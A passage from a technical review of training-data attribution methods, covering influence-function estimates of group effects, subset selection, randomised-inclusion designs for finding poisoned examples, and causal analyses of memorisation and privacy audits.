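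The guarantee covers the total error, so individual scores can still be wrong. At $p = 0.5$, changing one example's score by $\beta$ adds $\beta^2/4$ to the error. In the threshold example, where the correct score is 0.246, a tolerance of 0.01 would let a developer misstate a single score by almost 0.2. Catching a developer who halved all ten scores would require a tolerance below 0.038, and the third party would need on the order of 700 training runs, before multiplying by the constants in the proof.

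Scores can also pass when effects don't add up at all, because the protocol compares them only with the best additive scores. In the threshold example at $p = 0.9$, the correct scores are 0.0074 each, and a third party would rightly accept them as optimal. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would also accept scores of zero, even though deleting all ten examples eliminates the behaviour. To catch this, the third party should compare $B_{\ge 2}$ with the variance of the score, which it can compute from the same models. If the claim concerns a particular group of examples, it should also ask for models trained without that group.

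## Estimating the effect of a group without retraining

Training a model without a group of examples is the most direct way to measure the group's effect, but an investigator may have thousands of candidate groups and enough compute for only a few training runs. The usual shortcut is to add up the influence scores of the group's members. The scores can be added because the influence function is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the behaviour score changes at a constant rate as an example's weight falls to zero.

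*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) splits the error in influence-function estimates of a group's effect into two parts with different causes. Most later methods correct only one of them.

### Two sources of error

Let $g_G$ be the sum of the example gradients in a group $G$. Adding up influence scores amounts to assuming that removing the group shifts the parameters by

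$$\delta_{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_G$$

and that the behaviour score then changes by $\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\delta_{\text{inf}}$.

The parameter shift is wrong because $H$ is the Hessian of the whole training set, including the group. When the group leaves, its own contribution, $H_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G}\nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta)$, leaves with it. The remaining data constrain the parameters less, so the parameters move further. Taking this into account gives

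$$\delta_{\text{Newton}} = \frac{1}{n}\,(H - H_G)^{-1} g_G.$$

This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces the loss on the remaining data with the quadratic that best matches it at the current parameters and moves to that quadratic's minimum. In linear regression the loss is already quadratic, so the step gives exactly the retrained parameters.

The other error comes from treating the behaviour score as a straight line when it may curve as the parameters move. According to Koh and colleagues' Proposition 2, the Newton estimate of the change in the score differs from the summed influence by

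$$\underbrace{\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}(\delta_{\text{Newton}} - \delta_{\text{inf}})}_{\text{change in the Hessian}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_{\text{Newton}}^{\top} H_\phi\, \delta_{\text{Newton}}}_{\text{curvature of the score}} \;+\; \text{third-order terms},$$

where $H_\phi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour score. The Newton estimate has an error of its own if the loss isn't quadratic, but Koh and colleagues found it to be small on most of their datasets.

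In the earlier example of a model trained on five 0s and five 1s, the 1s supply half of the Hessian. Accounting for their removal from the Hessian doubles the estimated parameter change from −0.25, the summed influence, to the correct value of −0.5.

### Influence scores in logistic regression

In 2019, Koh and colleagues tested summed influence on logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the classifier without each group. They chose mostly groups of similar examples to try to make the approximation fail.

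The sums were often far from the actual effects. They tended to have the right sign but to be too small. They still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. In a separate test that grouped sentences by which of 380 crowdworkers wrote them, the rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86.

Group size may explain part of these correlations. The largest constructed groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have both larger summed influences and larger effects. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem for some groups by varying the average influence at a given size. Under their theory, the correlations could have been much weaker than those they found. They did not determine why the correlations were so strong on real data or whether they would be as strong for neural networks.

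They also couldn't fully explain why the Newton step was so much more accurate than summed influence. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, answered this for logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, and we remove $k$ examples, where $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. For a random group, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step is proportional to $kd/n^2$. The average gap between the Newton step and summed influence is proportional to

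$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

With 1,000 parameters and ten removed examples, this makes the error of summed influence about ten times that of the Newton step. The result is weaker for the worst possible group of a given size. Once such a group has more examples than the model has parameters, both quantities are proportional to $k^2/n^2$, and the theorem no longer shows that the Newton step is better.

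### When the sum has the wrong size or sign

Duplicates show how large the error can be. Suppose a group consists of $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, and the behaviour score is linear in the parameters. Koh and colleagues show that the Newton estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{1 - ch}$$

times the summed influence. Leverage is the share of the Hessian that one copy supplies in its own direction. If $h = 0.09$, ten copies supply 90% of it. Removing all ten leaves only a tenth of the original constraint, so the score changes by ten times the sum of their influence scores.

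The error grows quickly as the last few copies are removed. If each of the ten copies has an influence score of 1 unit, removing five has an effect of 9 units, removing nine has an effect of 47, and removing all ten has an effect of 100. Removing the last copy therefore adds 53 units, more than removing the other nine combined, although all ten have the same score.

Groups of different examples can even have a sum with the wrong sign. Suppose that in a linear regression a group has a summed influence of +1, of which +2 comes from a parameter shift in one direction and −1 from a shift in another. If the group supplies 10% of the Hessian in the first direction and 90% in the second, the actual change in the score is

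$$\frac{2}{1-0.1} - \frac{1}{1-0.9} \approx -7.8.$$

Koh and colleagues built a dataset with this property. They drew 120 training points from two overlapping clusters in 60 dimensions and found the pairs of points for which $\delta_{\text{inf}}$ and $\delta_{\text{Newton}}$ differed most in direction. They then solved for a test input on which the two estimates were almost uncorrelated, and for some pairs the estimates had opposite signs. They chose both the pairs and the test input to make the method fail, so the example proves that sign errors can happen but doesn't show how often they do.

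#### Removal and addition

Summed influence overestimates the effect of adding the ten copies, though it underestimates the effect of removing them. To predict the effect of adding them, we use influence scores from the model trained without them. These scores don't include the constraint that the copies will add, so their sum is ten times too large, whereas the sum for removal is ten times too small. Koh and colleagues mention both tendencies, but the sign error shows that neither always holds.

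### Correcting the change in the Hessian

A Newton step requires a new matrix inversion for every group, which takes a lot of computation even for moderately large models. Its estimates are also not additive, so an investigator can no longer find the most influential group by sorting examples by their individual scores.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, approximate the correction without a new inversion. If $s$ is the share of the Hessian that a group of duplicates supplies, the correct factor is

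$$\frac{1}{1-s} = 1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots$$

Summed influence keeps only the 1, and the second-order method also keeps the $s$. For a group that makes up a small fraction of the data, the estimated shift is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I + H^{-1}H_G\right)H^{-1}g_G.$$

Multiplying $H_G$ by $g_G$ combines each member's second derivatives with every member's gradient, so the estimate includes interactions between pairs of members. It still treats the behaviour score as linear in the parameters.

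Basu and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining logistic regression models, using groups of 1.6% to 60% of the data. On handwritten digits, the second-order method improved the correlation by at least 15% for groups drawn from a single class. For random groups containing more than 36% of the data, the improvement was almost always above 40%. However, for a small neural network with two hidden layers, neither method's estimates correlated significantly with the actual effects.

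*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects each example's influence separately. The rescaled score is the Newton estimate of the effect of removing that example alone. For logistic regression, this means dividing the example's influence by $1-h$, where $h$ is its leverage. A group's score is still the sum of its examples' scores, so sorting the examples still finds the group of a given size with the largest estimated effect. In tests on five datasets, with 0.1% to 5% of the training data removed, the rescaled sums closely matched both the Newton estimates and the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect. The improvement was largest when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples, because single examples then have high leverage.

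Rescaling barely improves the estimate for duplicates, because the correction for each copy doesn't account for the others. In the ten-copy example, it multiplies the sum by only 1.1. The accuracy theorem for rescaled influence assumes that different examples overlap little, and in this example it applies only when at most five copies are removed.

### Correcting for the curvature of the score

Heo and colleagues keep the ordinary parameter shift and correct the other error. They expand the behaviour score to second order:

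$$\phi(\hat\theta + \delta) - \phi(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_\phi\,\delta.$$

Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, so that $\delta_{\text{inf}}$ is the sum of the group's $u_i$ divided by $n$. Substituting it for $\delta$ gives the estimated effect of removing the group:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G}\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j \in G}u_i^{\top}H_\phi\,u_j.$$

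The first sum is the ordinary influence estimate, and the second has a term for every pair of examples. If the behaviour score is a loss that curves upwards, a pair's term is positive when the two examples shift the parameters in similar directions and negative when the directions are opposite. Adding the group instead of removing it reverses every shift, which changes the sign of the first sum but not of the second, because each term in the second contains two shifts.

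When we add examples to lower a loss, the pairwise term penalises similar examples, which correctly represents diminishing returns. But it can't correct the error in the estimated parameter shift, and it is zero if the behaviour score is linear in the parameters. The table compares the methods when ten copies of an example, each with leverage 0.09, are removed and the score is linear. Changes are measured in units of one copy's influence. In linear regression, the actual change is 100 units.

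| Method | What it corrects | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | Nothing | 10 |
| Pairwise term | Curvature of the score | 10 |
| Rescaled influence | Each example's own share of the Hessian | 11 |
| Second-order influence | Part of the group's share of the Hessian | 19 |
| Newton step | The group's whole share of the Hessian | 100 |

#### Removing duplicates when the score is a loss

Heo and colleagues write that when removing near-duplicates would lower a loss, the pairwise term shrinks the predicted benefit and so captures diminishing returns. But under the duplicate formula, each further removal shifts the parameters more than the one before, which suggests increasing returns.

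We can settle this by removing all five 1s from the training data of the model trained on five 0s and five 1s. The behaviour score is the loss on a test number, which is half the squared distance between that number and the parameter.

| Test number | Actual change in loss | Summed influence | With the pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.375 | +0.125 | +0.156 |
| 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.094 |
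| −1 | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.344 |

If removal raises the loss, as it does for a test number of 1, the pairwise term improves the estimate slightly. If the test number is −1, removal lowers the loss by more than summed influence predicts, and the term makes the estimate worse. If the test number is 0, the two errors cancel, so adding the term, which corrects only one of them, makes a correct estimate wrong. Using the Newton shift in both parts of the formula gives the exact change in all three cases.

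The same conflict explains an exception in Koh and colleagues' results. Summed influence underestimated the actual effect in every setting except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. For those groups, the change in the Hessian increases the true benefit relative to the sum, while the curvature of the loss reduces it.

#### Comparisons with retraining

Despite this weakness, the pairwise term did well when Heo and colleagues compared it with retraining. They tested six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, similar small networks on clothing images, concrete strength and Parkinson's disease measurements, and a larger image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10. Each group had 400 training examples, or 100 for the small concrete dataset, and consisted of one random example and those for which the model gave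 the most similar outputs. For each combination, they removed 50 groups one at a time, retrained the model, and measured the change in average held-out loss.

The estimate with the pairwise term had the highest rank correlation in all six cases, and improved on summed influence by up to 0.67. The correlation for summed influence ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost none in the harder cases. All groups in a comparison were the same size, so size couldn't raise the correlation as it may have done in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Also adding Basu and colleagues' second-order correction either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Correcting both errors is exact in linear regression but can make the estimate worse in a neural network, where the estimated Hessian correction is unreliable.

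The improvement is probably due in part to the choice of behaviour score. Hu and colleagues point out that if the score is the training loss itself, its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so every influence score is zero. Average held-out loss is likely to have a small gradient for the same reason, which leaves most of the information in the second-order term. We have no similar reason to expect a rate of misaligned answers to be near its minimum, so the improvement may not carry over to that score.

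A rate can also curve in the other direction. In the earlier example, each of ten harmful examples adds 1 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer, and the rate with all ten is 98%. Removing five lowers the rate by 71 points, but the first-order estimate at the full set is a fall of 9 points. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 30 points.

Koh and colleagues suggest instead shifting the model's parameters by the estimated amount and measuring the score on the altered model. In the log-odds example, this would give the full 71 points if the estimated shift were right. In their experiments, it reduced the error when the score was test loss, but didn't help much when the score was the loss on the removed examples. For a language model, it would mean running the test prompts on an altered copy for each group, which takes far less compute than retraining.

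#### Selecting data for Llama-3.1-8B

In their largest experiment, Heo and colleagues used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples separately for each of seven tasks. Their algorithm picks one example at a time, scoring examples higher if they should improve performance on the task and lower if they overlap with those already picked.

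Averaged over the seven tasks and five training runs, the data selected by the pairwise method gave a score of 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores. The difference was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 19% with ordinary influence, 47% with random selection and 53% with the pairwise method. Choosing examples whose internal representations resembled the target task did better on GSM8K, at 58%. The pairwise method was best on five of the seven tasks, and its selection step added only about 50 seconds of computing per task.

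This is good evidence that ignoring redundancy can ruin a selection, but weaker evidence that the estimated group effects are accurate, because Heo and colleagues never compared a group's predicted effect with the measured effect of adding or removing it. They computed the scores on a model already fine-tuned on a random sample, then trained the original model on the selected examples alone.

### Finding the most influential group

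Investigators often don't start with a known group and have to find one. For example, they might ask which 100 training examples would change a behaviour most if they were all removed. Hu and colleagues call this most influential subset selection. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so the usual method scores every example once and selects the highest-scoring ones.

Ordinary influence scores ignore leverage, so even the top-scoring example may not be the most influential one. Correcting every score for leverage fixes this in linear regression, but the sum of the corrected scores still doesn't equal the effect of the group.

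Suppose we want to find the most influential pair among two copies of example A and two copies of example B. Removing one A changes the score by 1.0, and removing one B changes it by 0.8. A has a leverage of 0.05, B has a leverage of 0.4, and the two examples are unrelated. Sorting by individual effect picks both copies of A, and removing them changes the score by 2.1. Removing both copies of B would change it by 4.8, according to the formula for duplicates.

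Sorting examples by their individual effects can also pick ones that cancel each other. Suppose that removing A, B or C alone raises the score by 1.0, 0.9 or 0.5, respectively. Sorting would pick A and B, but removing both raises the score by only 0.7, while removing A and C raises it by 1.5.

Hu and colleagues analyse an adaptive greedy method that can avoid this second mistake. It removes the top-scoring example, retrains the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats. After it removes A, removing B would lower the score by 0.3 and removing C would still raise it by 0.5, so the method picks C. For a particular linear-regression set-up with cancellation, Hu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best pair if that pair includes the most influential single example.

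The condition is necessary because the method can't undo a choice. In the example with duplicates, it first picks one A. The second A then has an effect of 1.1 and each B still has an effect of 0.8, so the method picks the second A and misses the better pair. In the ten-example threshold case, every leave-one-out effect is zero until four examples have been removed, so the method has no basis for its first four choices.

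In experiments on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, the adaptive method found groups with larger average effects than one-off sorting at every group size tested. However, it requires a round of retraining for each example selected. For the neural network, Hu and colleagues had to average over five models, and used approximations to keep the amount of computation manageable.

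Basu and colleagues instead search for all members of the group together, using their second-order estimate. This search found groups with higher estimated influence than sorting did, but they measured influence with the same estimate that the search maximises. Retraining without the selected groups would be a much stronger test.

### Scoring a group by the information it provides

Tailor and colleagues propose a score that isn't based on the loss at all. They approximate a trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. The score of a group $S$ for a given test input is the increase in uncertainty about the prediction when $S$ is missing from the training data $D$. For a Gaussian process, this information loss is

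$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v(D \setminus S)}{v(D)},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the prediction given the data in brackets.

This handles duplicates well. Suppose ten identical examples are the only data relevant to a prediction, and the variance is $1/(1+c)$ when $c$ of them are present. Removing one of the ten loses 0.05 nats of information, and removing all ten loses 1.20 nats, two and a half times the sum of the ten individual losses.

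Information loss takes a lot of computation because it depends on nearly the whole training set. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on $S$ alone. By this measure, one copy provides 0.35 nats and ten copies provide 1.20 nats, about a third of the 3.5 nats obtained by adding ten single-copy scores. Tailor and colleagues prove that information loss and information gain agree to leading order when the assumed noise in the data is very large. In that limit, however, both scores become sums over examples, so the proof best justifies substituting one for the other when neither represents any interference.

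Tailor and colleagues also state that information gain is submodular, meaning that an example's contribution never grows as the selected set gets larger. This would guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Submodularity holds for the duplicates but not in general. Suppose a prediction depends on an unknown number $a$, one training example measures $a + b$, and another measures $b$. The second example provides no information about $a$ by itself, but it does when combined with the first, so the guarantee fails for complementary examples.

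The results depend on the task. In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of the training images and mislabeled them, so that the pattern caused misclassification. Information loss retrieved all the relevant images among its top 50. An influence function retrieved 6%, but comparing the network's internal representations retrieved 98.5%, so similarity may explain most of the success. When they selected 500 images to train a new classifier, selecting by information gain gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random selection and 23.2% for the influence function. Information loss did much worse than information gain here.

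The scores have no sign and do not depend on the training labels. In the classification set-up, an image gets the same score whether its label is correct or wrong. The method can therefore find examples relevant to a prediction, but determining whether they promote or suppress it requires another method.

### Matching the method to the group

The evidence supports different first choices for different groups:

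| Group | First choice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A small random share of the data | Summed influence | Misses rare clusters that matter only as a whole |
| Dissimilar examples with high leverage | Rescaled influence | Ignores overlap between examples |
| A large or coherent group in a simple model | Newton step | A new matrix inversion for each group |
| Near-duplicates in a large model | Retraining without the whole cluster | Cost |
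| New data intended to lower a loss | Greedy selection with the pairwise term | Doesn't correct the parameter shift |
| An unknown group whose members may cancel | Adaptive greedy selection | Can't undo an early mistake |
| Examples that share a distinctive trigger | Information loss or similarity search | Doesn't show the direction of the effect |

An investigator should at least group near-duplicates before scoring any examples. Grouping identifies which examples to remove together when retraining, although it doesn't correct the summed score.

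Very little of this evidence comes from large language models. The largest model any of these studies retrained after removing a chosen group was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which Tailor and colleagues fine-tuned to classify pairs of sentences. They measured how often removal changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which doesn't test whether a method predicts the size of a group's effect. The accurate predictions for Gemma-2B described earlier were for random deletions, so they provide little evidence about coherent groups.

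All the local estimates also rely on derivatives at one set of trained parameters. If a behaviour has a sharp threshold and the model is far above it, the score is flat around those parameters, so higher-order terms add nothing. The estimated parameter shift might still capture a gradual internal change, which evaluating the shifted model could reveal. None of these studies has tried this on a misaligned language model and then retrained without the group to check the prediction.

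## Randomising which examples are included, in many runs or one

If a behaviour changes only once much of the data is gone, an experimenter can train on random subsets, some of which will be near the point where a single example changes the behaviour. Randomisation also makes the comparison fair, because if a coin flip decides whether an example is included, the runs with it and the runs without it differ systematically only because of that example. This takes many training runs, and much of the research is about using fewer, or just one.

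### The average marginal effect

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so that a small trigger pattern would make a classifier give the wrong label. Removing a random half of the data did not weaken the attack, which suggests that every leave-one-out effect was close to zero. The attack weakened only when the classifier was trained on smaller subsets, somewhere between 10% and 50% of the full size.

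Nobody knows in advance where this transition lies, so Lin and colleagues average over several inclusion rates. For each training run they draw $p$ at random, usually from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and include each example with probability $p$. The average marginal effect (AME) of an example is its expected effect $\tau_i(p)$ averaged over these rates. In the ten-example threshold case, the expected effects at these four rates are 0.017, 0.167, 0.251 and 0.066, so the AME is 0.125, whereas the leave-one-out effect is 0. Drawing $p$ uniformly from 0 to 1 would give the Shapley value, 0.1.

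All examples can share the same training runs. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) does this in the simplest way, by training one collection of models on random subsets and then, for each example, comparing the models that had it with the models that didn't. Lin and colleagues fit a regression, as for a datamodel, but mixing inclusion rates creates a complication. Runs with a high $p$ contain more of everything, so a plain 0-or-1 indicator for one example would pick up the effects of the others. They therefore code each example as

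$$\tilde x_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,p} \text{ if included}, \qquad \tilde x_i = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,(1-p)} \text{ if not},$$

where $v$ is the average of $1/(p(1-p))$ over the inclusion rates. This variable averages zero at every $p$, so the examples are uncorrelated even when $p$ varies. With unlimited data, each regression coefficient equals the example's AME divided by $\sqrt{v}$.

To save runs, Lin and colleagues assume that only $k$ of the $n$ examples have a nonzero AME. The lasso then needs a number of runs proportional to $k \log n$. For the 50 poisoned images, they trained about 12,500 models, one for every four examples.

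The lasso can still pick out harmless examples by chance. To control this, Lin and colleagues give every real example a "knockoff", a fake indicator drawn from the same random process but with no effect on training. Any weight the regression puts on knockoffs must be noise, so the size of those weights shows how large a real coefficient has to be to be credible.

With this safeguard, 96.9% of the images they flagged were poisoned, but they found only 54.4% of the poisoned images. Fine-tuning an existing model on each subset takes less compute than training from scratch, and with about 18,700 fine-tuned models they found 87.1% of the poisoned images. In another test, they ran three attacks at once, each with 20 poisoned images. For a given misclassified image, the method identified the attack responsible with 96% to 97% precision.

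#### Nested sources

Training data is often grouped, as when reviews are grouped by the user who wrote them. Lin and colleagues extend the method to two levels by randomising twice. They include each user in the training set with one probability, then each review by an included user with another. They use one regression to look for influential users and a second, on the same models, to check whether the effect belongs to the user as a whole or to particular reviews.

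They tried this on product reviews from about 300,000 users, whom they divided by date into 300 groups. Two of the groups contained a total of 15 poisoned users. With 1,500 models, the two-layer method found 60% of the poisoned users with no false alarms, while a single-layer analysis with the same number of models found none of them.

Poisoning is a favourable test, because a few examples cause the whole effect and the rest are irrelevant to the trigger. Harmful fine-tuning data can be much more redundant, as Paulo and colleagues' bad career advice was. If $k$ is close to $n$, the lasso doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed. Lin and colleagues' method also produces only one number per example, so one can't tell from the AMEs of ten threshold examples that deleting five of them would end the behaviour.

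### Memorisation as a causal effect

Even and colleagues study an outcome that is much easier to measure, the score that a membership inference attack gives each record, typically based on how well the model predicts it. Evaluations usually measure how well these scores separate members (records in the training data) from non-members. Even and colleagues instead ask how much including a record in the training data changes its own score, and define memorisation as this causal effect.

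Let $A_i$ be 1 if record $i$ is in the training set and 0 if not, and let $Y_i$ be its score. The quantity they estimate is the average direct effect defined earlier,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\big],$$

where the average runs over records, over which other records are included, and over the randomness of training. A low value can therefore mean that duplicates make each copy unnecessary, even though the model has retained the text.

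Even and colleagues match three ways of evaluating an attack to three kinds of causal study:

- **Many runs.** The evaluator trains a separate model for each record and flips a coin to decide whether to include it. This is a randomised trial.
- **One run.** The evaluator flips a coin for each of $n$ records and trains a single model on the ones that come up heads. This is a randomised trial with interference, because all the scores come from the same model.
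- **Zero runs.** The evaluator takes a finished model and compares records known to be in its training data with records known not to be. This is an observational study with interference and also confounding, since members and non-members may differ in ways that affect their scores.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) introduced the one-run design in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* to test claims of differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance for failure. Earlier audits needed hundreds of runs. Steinke and colleagues include or exclude each of many test records by an independent coin flip, then try to guess the flips from the finished model. Ignoring the allowance, the guarantee implies that each guess is right with probability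 at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$, so too many right guesses refute it. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven $\varepsilon$ of at most 4, a single run gave a lower bound of 1.8.

### Identification and consistency in a single run

In the one-run design, the natural estimate of $\tau$ is the average score of the included records minus the average score of the excluded ones. Even and colleagues prove that $\tau$ is identified, meaning the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. This holds because the coin flips ensure that any effect of record $j$ on record $i$'s score occurs equally often whether $i$ is included or excluded.

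Interference can also prevent consistency, which is a separate property. An estimate is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of records grows. Suppose a model memorises its training records only if one particular document is among them, and that a memorised record scores 1 and any other record 0. The document is included half the time, so $\tau$ is about 0.5. A single run gives an estimate of 1 if the document was included and 0 if it wasn't, however many records the run contains, so the estimate is not consistent. Averaging the estimates over many runs would give the right value, so $\tau$ is still identified.

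Even and colleagues rule out such cases by limiting how much one record can change the model's performance. They use two conditions from learning theory, known as algorithmic stability:

- **Error stability.** Replacing one training record changes the expected loss on a fresh record by at most $\alpha$.
- **Training stability.** Replacing one training record changes the loss on any other training record by at most $\beta$.

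The document in the example violates the second condition, because replacing it changes the score of every other included record by 1. If both conditions hold, the score is the negative of the loss, and scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - Ce^{-t}$ the error of the one-run estimate is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{n}} \;+\; \alpha\sqrt{nt} \;+\; \beta\sqrt{nt},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t$ sets the confidence level. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of randomised records grows. The other two come from interference and grow with $n$. Each coin flip can shift all the scores together by a small amount, and $n$ independent shifts add up to something of order $\sqrt{n}$ times their size.

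A single run is therefore informative only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 randomised records, and leaving out constants, the sampling term is about 0.03. An $\alpha$ of 0.00001 adds 0.0003 to the bound, but an $\alpha$ of 0.01 adds 0.32, which makes the bound nearly useless for a score between 0 and 1.

For regularised convex problems, such as ridge regression, $\alpha$ is about one over the total number of training records, which is easily small enough. Something close to this also holds for gradient training that stops early, if the loss is smooth and can't change too fast. Deep networks in general have no such guarantee. $\beta$ is zero for a model that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss on each training record is then zero whatever the other records are. This doesn't apply to a language model that sees most of its pretraining text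 once and never predicts it perfectly, so whether such a model is stable enough has to be tested by experiment.

Even and colleagues also report a negative result for models with far fewer parameters than randomised records. Under error stability and some technical conditions, $\tau$ itself approaches zero as the ratio of parameters to records shrinks. A model with so few parameters can't fit each record individually, so on average it does about as well on fresh records as on its training data. The attack then has no average effect to detect, though a few unusual records could still have large effects.

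#### How much interference costs in practice

Privacy audits give some idea of how much a single run loses. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) simulated private training with 1,000 parameters and a true $\varepsilon$ of 2. When each test example affected its own parameter, the audit's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ averaged 0.49. With eight examples per parameter, it rose to 0.62, still less than a third of the true value. The bound rose because more examples allow more confident guesses, but beyond a certain point interference outweighed this benefit. Interference explains only part of the gap between the bound and the true value, because a single run may also produce an output that happens to reveal little.

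Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) report in *Detectability without Interference* that similar examples interfere most, so they design test examples that strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect one another's. This improves an audit because the auditor can choose the examples. Someone investigating real training data can't choose them, and often wants to know about similar documents in particular.

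### Correcting a comparison made after training

People outside the lab that trained a model usually can't randomise which examples it was trained on. They can collect text that was almost certainly in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and compare it with text published after training ended. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can mislead, using the example of a model that ignores its data and always gives the same output. If the training books are from before 2020 and the comparison books are from after 2023, changes in vocabulary and topics are enough to tell them apart. A naive auditor would conclude that the model leaks its training data, although its output contains no information about that data.

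The standard correction uses the propensity score, $\pi(x)$, which is the probability that a record with features $x$ is a member. An evaluator can estimate it by training a classifier to separate members from non-members without looking at the audited model. Even and colleagues then reweight the non-members so that they resemble the members:

$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_{\text{members}} - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j \text{ non-member}} w_j Y_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\hat\pi_j}{1-\hat\pi_j},$$

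where $\bar Y_{\text{members}}$ is the members' average score, $n_1$ is the number of members, and $\hat\pi_j$ is the estimated propensity score of non-member $j$.

Suppose there are equal numbers of members and non-members. Members are 90% clean images and 10% noisy ones, and non-members are 10% clean and 90% noisy. Inclusion raises any image's score by 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8 for clean images and from 0.3 to 0.4 for noisy ones. The members then average 0.76 and the non-members 0.34, a difference of 0.42, of which 0.32 comes from the difference in noise. The correction gives each clean non-member a weight of 9 and each noisy one a weight of 1/9, which raises the non-members' average to 0.66 and leaves the correct difference of 0.1.

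This works only if every kind of record found among the members also had some chance of being a non-member. If clean images appeared only among the members, no non-members could stand in for them. Noisy images that appeared only among the non-members would be harmless, because they would get a weight of zero. Weak overlap is also a problem, since a non-member with a propensity of 0.99 gets a weight of 99. In Even and colleagues' error bound for this design, the sampling term is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of being a non-member, and an extra term accounts for errors in the estimated propensities.

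A strict cut-off date violates overlap if the date is one of the features, because the date then completely determines membership. To avoid this, Even and colleagues estimate propensities from word counts or a network's internal representation of the text, which can be similar for old and new documents. The analyst must then assume that documents with the same features would have had the same average score if the model hadn't trained on them, whatever their date, and the data can't confirm this.

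#### Tests of the correction

Even and colleagues report most results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Before correction | After correction | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, true propensities | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ridge regression, estimated propensities | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
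| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-70m | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

The ridge regression used simulated data, so the true propensities were available. The correction removed all of the bias with the true propensities, but only about two thirds of it with estimated ones. The reference for this test comes from retraining 400 times, while in the other two tests it comes from non-members drawn from the same distribution as the members.

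For CIFAR-10, Even and colleagues built the shift with the mixture of clean and noisy images described above, which guarantees overlap. The appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.75 before correction and 0.66 after, against the same reference of 0.65, but the corrected figure is close to the reference in both sets.

The fine-tuning test is closer to a real dispute about training data. Even and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. Comparing those titles with titles from the second Trump administration made the attack look almost perfect, because the two administrations write so differently. The corrected result closely matched the result of a comparison with the unused half of the Biden titles.

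They also applied the correction to the pretrained model Pythia-12b, using six collections of text. For scientific papers, medical articles and computer code, members and non-members were easy to tell apart by their words alone, and the correction removed most of the apparent memorisation. For Wikipedia, a technology news forum and general web text, members and non-members differed less, and the correction was smaller. These results agree with earlier findings that membership inference attacks work poorly on pretrained models, but there was no randomised reference for checking the corrected values directly.

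These are good results for removing confounding, but they provide little evidence about interference. In the simulations, the one-run and many-run results were nearly the same because interference was negligible, and the tests on neural networks didn't compare the two designs. A test with many near-duplicates would be much more demanding.

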